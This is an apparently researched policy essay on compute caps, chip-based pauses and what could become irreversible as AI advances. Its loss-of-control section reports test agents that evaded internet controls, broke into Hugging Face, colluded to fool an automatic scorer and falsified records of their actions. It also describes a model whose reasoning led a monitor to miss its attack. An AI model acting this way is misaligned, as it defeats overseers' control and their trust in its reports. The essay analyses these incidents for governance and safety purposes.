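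Experience with LEAP suggests there may be little warning of advances in AI. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year, AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours.

A warning is also useful only if somebody acts on it. Sarma and colleagues observed early in 2026 that AI had already passed many thresholds that would once have seemed remarkable, and that no single one had changed policy dramatically. On 12 June that year, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. So governments can act quickly once they are alarmed. But the order came after the models' release, and it could work only because Anthropic still controlled access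 to them. It would have been useless if the company had published the weights.

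## What does a compute cap close off, and for how long?

Supporters of a compute cap want governments to act before there are dangerous weights to publish. Nobody can reliably tell what a model will be able to do until it has been trained. Supporters would therefore limit the amount of computation, which officials can measure beforehand. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly but chose computing power as the available substitute. How well a cap works, and how much else it blocks, depends on how closely computing power tracks the danger.

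### Measuring a training run

A rough estimate of a training run's size needs only two numbers: the model's parameters (its weights) and the tokens, or fragments of text, that it learns from. For each token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations each. The total in FLOP is therefore about

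6 × parameters × training tokens

The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters on each token, and its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about three times the limit in the draft treaty.

An inspector can check the total computation by multiplying the number of chips by their working speed and the time they ran. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. Frontier models take far more. William Fithian, a statistician who helped write the hardwired-pause proposal, told Nautilus that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months to train on more than 100,000 chips. If 100,000 chips had each worked as fast as the H100s, the run would have used between 1.0 and 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP.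 Newer chips are faster, so the real figure is probably higher.

### Why chips are easier to regulate than ideas

In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre compares large amounts of computing power to enriched uranium, because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. Unlike software, a data centre can't be copied at almost no cost and sent across a border.

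The chip supply chain also depends on very few companies. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it relies on a single German firm for their mirrors, according to an article in Mint by the hardwired-pause researchers. Scher and colleagues add that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, while two or three firms dominate high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. A few governments could therefore control the supply of new chips. There are also records of existing chips, since companies that spend millions on equipment generally report it to reduce their taxes. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with about 10,000 H100s, but that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

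The treaty would restrict research into better training methods even though ideas leave fewer traces. Inspectors would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, which Scher and colleagues think is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments could also scan what people ask AI systems to do, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that running a model takes so few chips that governments would have to monitor nearly all chips.

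### Three proposals

| Proposal | Limit | Exemptions | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | 10^24 FLOP for training a new model; 10^23 for further training of an older one | Safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses that officials judge safe | Until development is judged safe, possibly decades |
| Aguirre's caps | 10^27 FLOP in total; 10^20 FLOP per second when running | Developers need not report models below 10^25 FLOP and 10^18 FLOP per second | No end date; adjustable |
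| Hardwired pause | No new chips that can train frontier models | Possibly, declared research at internationally governed sites | About ten years |

The treaty has a separate limit for older models because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Governments can't recall the many models whose weights are public, but they can try to stop anyone from improving them much. Owners would have to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments lift the restrictions only when safety researchers have a years-long record of success and broadly agree on how to control superintelligence. They also think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

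Aguirre's cap on total computation is a thousand times looser. It would have allowed every model that existed when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the largest training runs probably used just over 10^26 FLOP. But the report also found that the largest runs grow about fivefold a year. At that rate, they would grow tenfold and reach the cap in about 17 months, and Astra has probably reached it already. His other limit, on how fast a system may run, would affect only very large systems. A model that uses a trillion parameters on each token needs about two trillion operations per token, so the limit of 10^20 FLOP per second would allow it to produce 50 million tokens a second.

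The hardwired pause would restrict chips rather than cap the compute used in a training run. Wesley Holliday told Nautilus that inference-only chips would lack certain operations that training needs, and that manufacturers could restrict them to models that had passed safety standards. The start-up Taalas already makes an extreme version. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes how the company permanently etches the weights of one small Meta model into a chip, which can then run only that model, with minor adjustments. Such chips would sell better during a pause, because the models built into them would go out of date more slowly.

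### How a fixed cap drifts

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, then after five years each operation would achieve as much as 243 (3^5) did at the start. Developers could then comply with an unchanged cap of 10^25 FLOP and still train models that would have needed 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP when the cap began.

The best recent estimate is twice that rate, but it is very uncertain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

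C = k log F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within the same family, which share a training method. They could then work out how quickly b had risen among the leading models, which was 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, the compute needed for a given capability falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

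Only three families of models, all from Meta, had enough data. The central estimates for them were 4, 5 and 20, and the full range ran from 1, which would mean no drift, to 50. When Ho and colleagues looked at the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate was 9.

Other researchers have published lower and higher figures. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates about 1.6× a year if the amount of data and model size stay fixed. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the MIRI Technical Governance Team, whose institute drafted the treaty, estimates 16× to 60× a year.

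| Estimate | Yearly factor (range) | What a 10^25 cap permits after five years, in FLOP at the original efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| Rate used in the treaty | 3 | 2.4 × 10^27 |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6 (1–50) | 7.8 × 10^28 |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | 9 (3–40) | 5.9 × 10^29 |
| MIRI Technical Governance Team | 16–60 | 1.0 × 10^31 or more |

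The highest figures are probably too high to apply under a worldwide cap. They measure how quickly developers reduce the cost of matching what another model can already do, and part of that speed may come from copying or learning from the stronger model. If the cap had stopped everyone from building the stronger model, developers would not have it to match or learn from.

A cap might also slow the drift itself. Estimates put the gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at a factor of 22,000. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues could account for less than a factor of 100 in small training runs. Much of the rest came from innovations that help more as runs get larger, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Some apparent progress in algorithms therefore resulted from growth in computing power,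 which a cap would stop. But these small experiments may be a poor guide to runs of 10^25 FLOP, and companies that couldn't use more compute would have a stronger reason to look for better methods.

Ho and colleagues' results suggest that a cap would slow progress but not stop it. The leading models gained about 0.55 points a year on the study's scale. If training compute were frozen, better algorithms would still add about 0.3 points a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5, so progress would be roughly half as fast on the central estimate.

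To hold capability constant, governments would have to keep lowering the cap. If efficiency rises sixfold each year, a cap of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to 1.3 × 10^21 within five years, well below the level at which the treaty begins monitoring. Barnett thinks this kind of regulation would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Progress can also come in jumps that give little warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2. They conclude that a compute cap must be accompanied by a ban on some research, though they admit that banning research is normally a bad idea.

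### How long could governments enforce a cap?

A cap stops working when a dangerous training run becomes small enough to escape detection. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a summary of a 2026 paper, puts that point at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, or somewhat higher if the developer conceals the chips. Suppose a dangerous run now needs 100,000. If efficiency rises by a factor of 1.6 each year, the run would need only 10,000 after about five years. At a factor of three a year, that would take about two years, and at a factor of six, about 15 months. If the dangerous run now needs a million chips, those times double.

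A ten-year pause looks optimistic unless algorithms improve slowly or governments restrict research as well as compute. The article in Mint acknowledges that the pause's length depends on gains in training efficiency. Retiring old training chips, as the article proposes, would gain some time because fewer chips could then be hidden.

Growing stocks of chips can also shorten an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) analyzes a pause in which two rival countries stop improving their AI models, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. Either country could secretly resume development, and the more chips it had, the less time the other would have to respond. The country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up with the leader's paused models at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months after two years. As that time shrinks, each country has to monitor the other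 more closely to deter cheating. After 18.9 months, the burden of monitoring exceeds the value of the agreement.

Halving the cost of monitoring would make the agreement last 31.8 months, while doubling it would make the agreement not worth starting. Gan assumes how much the countries value each outcome, so these durations are only illustrative. But the mechanism is a good reason to stop making training chips during a long pause instead of only banning training on them. Stopping production would also reduce the overhang when the pause ends.

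### Gains from running a model for longer

A cap on training compute would not stop developers from letting a model reason for longer, try a problem many times, or work in a team with copies of itself. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that such methods can give models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP the capabilities of frontier models.

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the consequences depend on whether the extra computation is used when customers run a model or inside the laboratory. If it is used when customers run the model, somebody has to pay for it every time, so the first human-level systems might be too expensive to use widely. Limits on training compute would also become a poor guide to what a system can do. Inside the laboratory, a company could let a model work for a long time on many problems, then train a successor to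 give those answers directly. The successor could repeat the process with harder problems, which Ord thinks might lead to a form of self-improvement.

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord examined where the gains of OpenAI's early reasoning models came from. Developers improved these models partly by letting them run for longer and partly through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises on problems and receives rewards for success. The same improvement required either 100 times as much computation to run the model or about 10,000 times as much for reinforcement learning. So a cap on training may still let developers improve performance by running models for longer, which required the smaller increase in computation.

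*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times more compute to train a model can cut the compute needed to run it by about a factor of 10. If this tradeoff also works in reverse, a model trained on 10^25 FLOP could match one trained on 10^26 to 10^27 by using ten times as much compute for each answer. That would be too expensive for many everyday services, but a laboratory or a state with one important problem to solve could easily afford it. A training cap would therefore restrict the best-funded users least.

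Scher and colleagues focused on training because it was not obvious that running the models of August 2025 could do much towards creating superintelligence. That reason is now much weaker. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that AI is helping to build the next generation of AI. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that governments have to control how people run models once dangerous ones exist. Aguirre's limit on running speed is a crude way to do this. Inference-only chips that accept only approved models would be more precise, but they would still let an approved model work on a problem for as long as its user could pay.

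### What else would a cap block?

None of these proposals would take away the AI that people already use. Rodriguez argues that today's models alone could transform science, medicine and the economy. IFP, an American think tank, stresses that slower progress could mean losing out on economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases. Under the break-even rule, only the benefits that the cap blocks count against it, so it matters which of these benefits need a larger general model.

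Many scientific and medical uses of AI would still be possible under a compute cap. AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10^22 FLOP to train, so the treaty would have allowed it without approval. Adapting an existing model usually takes even less compute. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on a further billion tokens of medical text takes about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, or a few hours on sixteen H100s.

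But some specialised models already exceed the treaty's limit. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code, which took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. A successor would need an exemption that neither the United States nor China vetoed. Under Aguirre's cap, it could use more than 400 times as much training compute as Evo 2 without an exemption.

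A compute cap would mainly close off better general reasoning. A more capable general model might connect findings from several fields, or suggest an explanation for a disease that specialists had not considered. A narrow model can't easily do this, because its developers have to know in advance what they want it to predict. Running existing models for longer might provide some of the same benefit, but nobody knows how much.

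How much a compute cap would set back security engineers depends on who else obeys it. They need stronger models mainly because attackers may have them. If every country observed the cap, attackers would be held to the same level, and engineers could use existing models to find and repair faults. If only one country observed it, its engineers might face attackers with better foreign models. A cap does nothing to weaken a natural pandemic, so if designing a vaccine in time required a model above the cap, the vaccine would come too late even if every country complied.

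The method of restriction also affects how much harmless work it blocks. An official can use a FLOP limit to distinguish AlphaFold from Astra, but a chip that can't train models can't train either of them. Once the old chips had left service, a hardwired pause could therefore stop small scientific models that the treaty would allow. To avoid this, the proposal includes "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training chips for declared and transparent work. A ban on better training methods has a similar problem, because a method that makes a dangerous model cheaper to train may do the same for a medical one. Scher and colleagues hope to keep the ban narrow but expect it must be "somewhat broad within AI".

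A pause might also reduce competition. Mint's article warns that the companies with approved models could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them. Customers would then pay more for existing AI, and those companies would have a reason to oppose ending the pause.

### How hard would each cap be to undo?

A number in a rule is the easiest limit to change. Under the treaty, the head of its technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting would endanger security, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. This emergency procedure suits lowering a threshold much better than raising one, since a needlessly low threshold is rarely an urgent threat to security. Either country could veto an ordinary increase, so a threshold might never be raised even though changing the number could take only a day.

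Once a compute cap is raised, developers can train the models it had blocked, but lowering a cap doesn't remove the models they trained under the old one. This supports starting with a low cap, as the treaty does, provided that somebody will raise it when the evidence justifies a higher one.

A temporary ban on using chips for training is also quick to lift. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the government could, as a stopgap, require AI companies to use all their computing power to run models for customers. When the rule ended, the same chips could return to training almost at once. Aguirre describes enforcing such limits with chips that stop working unless a regulator keeps renewing their permission. Officials could then end a cap by issuing new permissions. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips of this kind would take two to five years to develop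 if they had to withstand covert tampering by a capable state.

Removing the hardware is far harder to reverse. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled the existing chips and their supply chain, a country might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. They chose to keep the chips, partly to preserve the benefits of existing AI. The hardwired pause would keep the factories running but change what they make, so recovery would probably take less than a decade.

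Chip design doesn't have to be the slowest part of that recovery. In May 2016, Google announced its first AI chip, which could run models but not train them. According to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026), Google's first training system was in use twelve months later, although work on it was well underway before the announcement.

Memory and packaging could take longer to recover. In 2025, the four largest designers of AI chips used about 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and about 90% of its advanced packaging capacity, which joins that memory to the processor, according to *Measured from the feed* (2026). Taalas's chip needs neither. If chips like it replaced the current ones, memory and packaging factories would lose most of their business, and many would probably close or switch to other products. New factories take years to build. Advanced processor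 production would be safer, because the four designers used only about 12% of it. Governments could shorten the recovery by choosing inference-only chips that still use high-bandwidth memory.

A longer rebuilding time, like a lower chance of repeal, raises the danger needed to justify the restriction. Suppose again that society loses 3% of the technology's remaining value for each year it needlessly goes without the technology. If rebuilding takes ten years, society keeps only about 74% of the value, even if the legislature repeals the pause the moment it learns that the technology is safe. In the worked example, the danger needed rises from 1.0% to about 3.3%, or to about 1.8% if rebuilding takes three years.

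The extra loss from a pause may be justified if a legal limit alone would be too easy to break. If the danger is 5%, a cap that governments can lift at once is worth 85.5 if everybody obeys it, while a pause with a ten-year recovery is worth about 63. A pause that prevented all of the harm would be the better choice only if cheating under the legal cap would allow more than about 45% of that harm. With a three-year recovery, this threshold falls to about 15%. The scientific preserves could shorten the recovery further by keeping some training chips, and people who know how to run them, at work. Governments that wanted to resume could then begin with one closely watched training run while the factories recovered.

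## What becomes irreversible if AI development continues?

The break-even rule uses a single number, L, for all the permanent harm AI might do. But at least five things could become hard to undo if development continues, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

| What becomes hard to undo | Kind of evidence | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of model weights | Observed | Sudden |
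| Loss of control over an AI system | Temporary losses observed in incidents; permanent loss theoretical | Sudden or gradual |
| Dependence on AI | Loss of skill measured in small studies; permanence theoretical | Gradual |
| Investment and the interests it creates | Spending observed; lasting political effect inferred | Gradual |
| Political power or values fixed with the help of AI | Theoretical | Sudden or gradual |

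Sceptics such as Narayanan, Kapoor and Matthew Barnett doubt that much of this would be permanent. They expect institutions to adapt as AI slowly spreads, or people to fix its faults as they use it. Their argument is much stronger for lost skills than for published model weights.

### Published weights

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can monitor its use, cut off abusers, update its safeguards or withdraw it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that once someone downloads the weights, the developer loses these powers over that copy. The person who downloaded it can remove the safeguards, retrain the model for another purpose and pass it on without the developer knowing.

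The available remedies are partial. Websites can stop hosting a dangerous model, which is a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but determined people can still find copies elsewhere. Developers can publish a safer version but can't make anyone install it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes ways to watermark weights and to trace a modified copy back to the original model. Both methods make anonymous misuse harder, but people can defeat them with some effort.

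How much harm a release does is less clear. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120B in August 2025, it tested the model's practical knowledge of dangerous biology. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Other public models did about as well, so this release probably added little danger. But the small gap between gpt-oss-120B and the closed model suggests that a dangerous capability could become public soon after closed models acquire it.

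Slow adoption offers little protection against misuse of a public model, because one malicious group with a copy may be enough to cause harm. Some of that harm can be repaired. If the model finds flaws in software, for example, engineers can use the same model to find and fix them. But if it gives instructions for making a pathogen, those instructions stay dangerous even after better models are released.

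Publishing weights also has lasting benefits. Outsiders can audit the models and adapt them to neglected languages, and users depend less on a few companies. A ban on publishing any weights could therefore increase that dependence and concentrate power further.

### Loss of control

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) defines loss of control as a developer's inability to reliably predict or steer a system. The loss is irreversible only if people can't regain control. In theory, a system pursuing almost any goal would achieve more of it with extra resources, and less if people switched it off. A capable enough system might therefore conceal its actions, copy itself or disable the tools people use to oversee it.

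The most serious public incident so far took place in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

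*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the non-profit evaluator METR with help from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from a group of 198 that none of its models had solved.

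OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, after a security alert, and regained control. It later quarantined the weights of the main model involved. But one of its teams had noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, about eight weeks before the alert. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant the agents' communication was.

Anthropic has reported four incidents in which its Claude models entered real organisations' systems during tests. The company had told the models that they had no internet access, but because of a configuration error they did. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. When researchers re-ran parts of that incident, the model stopped only if they gave it unambiguous evidence that the systems were real. Another model stopped its attack when it identified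 its mistake, but carried on in most re-runs.

These incidents show that current models can take seriously harmful actions that nobody asked for, and that tests before release can miss this tendency, as Anthropic's did. They are not evidence that models have long-term goals of their own or that people could not stop them. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight.

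OpenAI's agents went further and falsified records of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined, though only on a small scale and apparently to deceive the scorer. Both companies also tested with weaker safeguards than customers' versions have. OpenAI found that its usual ChatGPT setup could make such attacks on infrastructure over a hundred times less likely.

Controlled experiments are less conclusive. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025 and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence, not a probability. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting its results to hold in real use. Only two addressed whether a model could copy itself and keep running without help, which would make control especially hard to regain, and their findings conflicted. The 2026 incidents partly make up for the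 studies' lack of realism, since the models attacked real systems, but the incidents provide little evidence about self-copying.

Sceptics can point out that OpenAI adapted by pausing some training, extending its monitoring and telling staff to halt the relevant activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. That is good evidence that a company can learn from an incident it survives, but the next warning may be harder to notice. Cotra, one of METR's investigators, argues in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that later agents could hide their actions better. She also puts the incident more than halfway to an AI takeover, but nobody has a way to measure that, so her estimate deserves little weight.

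Her concern about concealment has independent support. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report for the UK AI Security Institute, finds that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected. Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the target as simulated. Anthropic's newer live monitors did catch such behaviour reliably.

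### Dependence on AI

Dependence on AI can build up through many sensible choices. A hospital that uses AI to read scans may train fewer people to read them unaided, and after some years it can't easily go back. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) collects studies of how skills fade. After 12 weeks of AI-assisted work, 19 experienced endoscopists detected precancerous growths at a 21% lower rate without the AI. Students who had practised with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17% lower than others in exams without it. Neither result establishes that the loss is permanent.

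Park and colleagues' argument for permanence comes from a mathematical model:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

In Park and colleagues' model, H is human capability, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. The speed of learning is α, the speed of forgetting is β, and ε is a small capacity to learn from scratch, set at 0.01. People learn only from tasks they still do themselves, and at first they learn faster the more they already know. Park and colleagues conclude that recovery from near-zero capability takes roughly 1/(αε), or 100/α, which they consider far too long for institutions to plan for.

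The equation implies a much faster recovery if people stop delegating. With D at zero, anyone who starts with no skill reaches half of full capability in about 4.6/α, because learning speeds up once there is some skill to build on. In the model, the loss is permanent only if people keep delegating. Real recovery could be slower, since the equation leaves out the possibility that no experienced teachers remain.

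The sceptics have their strongest case here, because slow adoption gives people time to notice the loss, and practice can prevent it. Students whose AI tutor gave hints instead of answers showed no decline. Airline pilots largely kept the manual skills they still used, although 38% failed tests of basic awareness after long use of autopilots. In Park and colleagues' simulations, reserving a fifth of tasks for unaided work nearly doubled the capability people retained.

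Competition may stop firms from maintaining their workers' ability to work without AI, because a firm that pays to do so has higher costs than its rivals. A whole economy could then become dependent on AI even if most managers would prefer otherwise. This may be harmless while the technology works well; few people would want to end their dependence on electricity, for example. Dependence becomes dangerous when somebody has a good reason to switch the AI off, or when access ends suddenly, as it did for foreign users of two Anthropic models in June 2026.

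### Money and interests

Investment makes a technology harder to restrict because more people would lose money from a restriction. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion to build, lasts five years and costs $1 billion a year to run. Ignoring interest, it is worth building only if expected revenue is at least $3 billion a year. Once it exists, the investor will keep it running as long as revenue exceeds $1 billion a year. If revenue would be exactly $3 billion a year, a ban announced before construction costs the investor nothing, while the same ban on opening day costs $10 billion, which gives the investor a strong reason to lobby against it.

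AI companies' heavy investment is documented, but its lasting effect on legislation is an inference. *The Closing Window* rates the companies' political influence as reversible, with good reason. Chips go out of date within several years, so the sums at stake shrink unless companies keep investing. A cap on training would cost chip owners less than a total ban, since they could still use their chips to run existing models. Governments could also compensate owners to overcome their opposition.

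Companies sometimes stop development work even when they have a lot to lose. After the July incident, OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and it describes the cost and delay of its wider response as significant. But the hold was temporary and voluntary. A law that stopped such work for years would probably meet far more resistance.

### Political power and values

Dictatorships have often ended or changed because rulers died, successors had other ideas, or soldiers and officials refused to obey. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could remove all these causes of change. AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, and they would not age. A regime could also preserve its values exactly by storing them digitally. The paper argues that such a regime could last for millions of years, and plausibly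 trillions, if it faced no rival strong enough to overthrow it.

Preserving a regime's values exactly relies on error correction. Suppose the regime keeps three copies of the system that embodies its values, and each has an independent 1% chance of damage between checks. If the regime restores any damaged copy to match the majority, the majority is wrong only about once in 3,400 checks. With five copies, this falls to about once in 100,000. But extra copies don't help if they all share the same fault, so a mistake in the original values would persist too.

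This argument is about what would be technically possible, not what is likely. The writer Holden Karnofsky had earlier proposed that AI could make societies stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, published on Cold Takes, he names this as one of the weakest points in his argument and calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and his co-authors give a much fuller account, but nobody has observed anything like the regime they describe.

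The scenario also requires AI that reliably pursues the goals its owners give it. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic are evidence that developers can't yet ensure this. A ruler who depended on unreliable AI might lose control of it, but the result could still be permanent if the AI then held power itself.

Slow adoption across the economy would not necessarily prevent political lock-in, because a ruler might need AI only in the army, the police and the censor's office. Competing states are a better safeguard. Even temporary lock-in would matter, since a dictatorship that lasted fifty extra years would be irreversible for most people who lived under it.

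### Sudden and gradual irreversibility

In the worked example, a cap stopped being worthwhile once the government had more than an 81% chance of withdrawing a dangerous technology in time. If the danger is a public model that helps people make pathogens, that chance is close to zero. So any precaution has to come before the release, based on the evidence available then, and some precautions will turn out to have been unnecessary.

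This doesn't require a ban on every release, because developers can open access in stages, first through their own computers, then to selected researchers, and only then by publishing the weights. They can stop before the last stage, which nobody can undo. Similarly, before a company tests a dangerous model, it should isolate the model and decide who can stop the test.

When the harm is gradual, a government can proceed and correct its mistakes, but only if it notices them early enough. Suppose that dependence on an AI system does harm worth 20, and that ending the dependence would cost 10 today but 15% more each year. Ending it is worthwhile for about the first five years. After ten years the cost is about 40, so the government would rationally let the dependence continue, even though nobody chose it. Regular tests of how well doctors, pilots and public services manage without AI would make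 growing dependence easier to see. A cap on training larger models would help much less, because people can become dependent on the models they already have.

Loss of control can also be gradual. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a passive form, in which people hand decisions to AI systems because they trust them or have to keep up with competitors, until nobody can oversee the results. Uuk and colleagues left this form out of their review, so their verdict doesn't apply to it. Even the apparently sudden crisis at OpenAI built up over almost ten weeks, from the first unauthorised message on 12 May until the company began stopping the tests.

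Gradual dependence also makes sudden dangers worse. If hospitals, banks and power companies can't function without an AI system, officials will hesitate to switch it off during an emergency, when delay does the most harm. A government that plans to correct its mistakes later therefore needs to make sure essential services can still run without AI.

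## Do bans on technologies last?

A restriction can become as hard to give up as a technology. In the worked example, with a 5% danger, a compute cap was worth having only if the chance of repeal, q, was above about 53%. Nobody has measured q for technology bans as a group, but economists and political scientists have measured how long laws and programmes survive in general, and several well-known bans have lasted long enough to compare.

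### How long policies survive

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff compared measures that voters in American states narrowly passed with measures they narrowly rejected. His data covered more than 800 state policies since 1900, all with results within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. A proposal that wins 51% of the vote is hardly more popular than one that wins 49%, so if the narrow winners are much more often in force decades later, the vote itself is probably the cause.

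Zach Freitas-Groff of Stanford IRISS found that policies that narrowly passed a vote were 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or 100 years later than policies that narrowly failed. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force. Just under 40% of those that narrowly failed were also in force, having passed at a later attempt. He found a similar pattern in smaller samples of congressional legislation and foreign referendums.

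The 100-year figures can only come from the oldest votes, and the study did not examine whether later evidence counted against the policies that survived. The figures are therefore not estimates of q. But they suggest that a legislature shouldn't expect a cap to disappear just because opinion has changed. They also show that a rejected policy often gets another chance, so a government that declines to impose a cap this year may still impose one later, if the danger has not arrived by then.

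Freitas-Groff argues that policies persist because politicians and the public turn to other matters once a vote is over. He found that policies persisted less when they were likely to attract more interest after the vote, and he found some signs that they persisted less when politicians could adjust them by degrees. Both findings suggest that a compute cap would not last as long as a typical policy, because AI is likely to stay in the news and a FLOP limit is easy to raise or lower.

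US federal programmes change more often. Christopher Berry and William Howell, political scientists at the University of Chicago, studied all 2,059 programmes established between 1971 and 2003. UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* reports that in each of its first ten years, a programme had a 4 to 5% chance of changing or ending, and a 1% chance of ending. Over a decade, a programme therefore had roughly a 35 to 40% chance of changing or ending, and a 10% chance of ending. Programmes that survived their first decade became steadily safer.

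Formal repeal is harder still. Ragusa's *Undoing Past Policies* describes his study with Nate Birkhead of every bill introduced in Congress over 60 years. Repeals were less likely to pass than new laws, amendments, reauthorisations or spending bills. One reason is that legislators can revise a new bill until enough of them support it, whereas a repeal only lets them keep the old law or remove it. People who benefit from a law also organise to defend it, and the party that passed it does not want to give its opponents a victory. Repeal was most likely within ten years of passage, and when a united party had just returned to power after a long absence.

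Ragusa found little evidence that legislators repeal laws because the laws have proved defective. This counts against a cap, because q is the chance of repeal once evidence shows that the cap is no longer needed. If such evidence rarely leads to repeal, q may be little higher than the chance that Congress repeals any given law.

### Five restrictions compared

| Restriction | Began | What happened |
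|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of recombinant-DNA experiment | 1974 | Scientists replaced the halt with graded safety rules in 1975 |
| Civil supersonic flight over US land | 1973 | Regulators proposed a noise limit instead in 2026 |
| New genetically modified crops in the EU | 1998 | Approvals resumed in 2004, but most member countries forbid cultivation |
| Nuclear power in Germany | 2011 | The last reactors closed in 2023 |
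| Editing the human germline | 2015, with some national bans older | Still in force |

In 1974 a group of scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg called for a temporary halt to two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. *Trust in Science* describes these as experiments that might spread antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins, and experiments that used DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* explains that the halt was to last until an international conference had assessed the risks. The conference met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and adopted the principle that containment should be stricter for experiments with a higher estimated risk. Most of the research could then resume.

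The halt lasted less than a year and probably did little harm. The scientists who had stopped wanted to start again, had said when they would decide, and agreed on rules to replace the halt. Berg's own group had adopted an earlier voluntary moratorium in 1971, but *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts how rapid breakthroughs overtook it. One of them, a discovery about an enzyme that cuts DNA, made the experiments much simpler. Better algorithms could weaken a compute cap in the same way.

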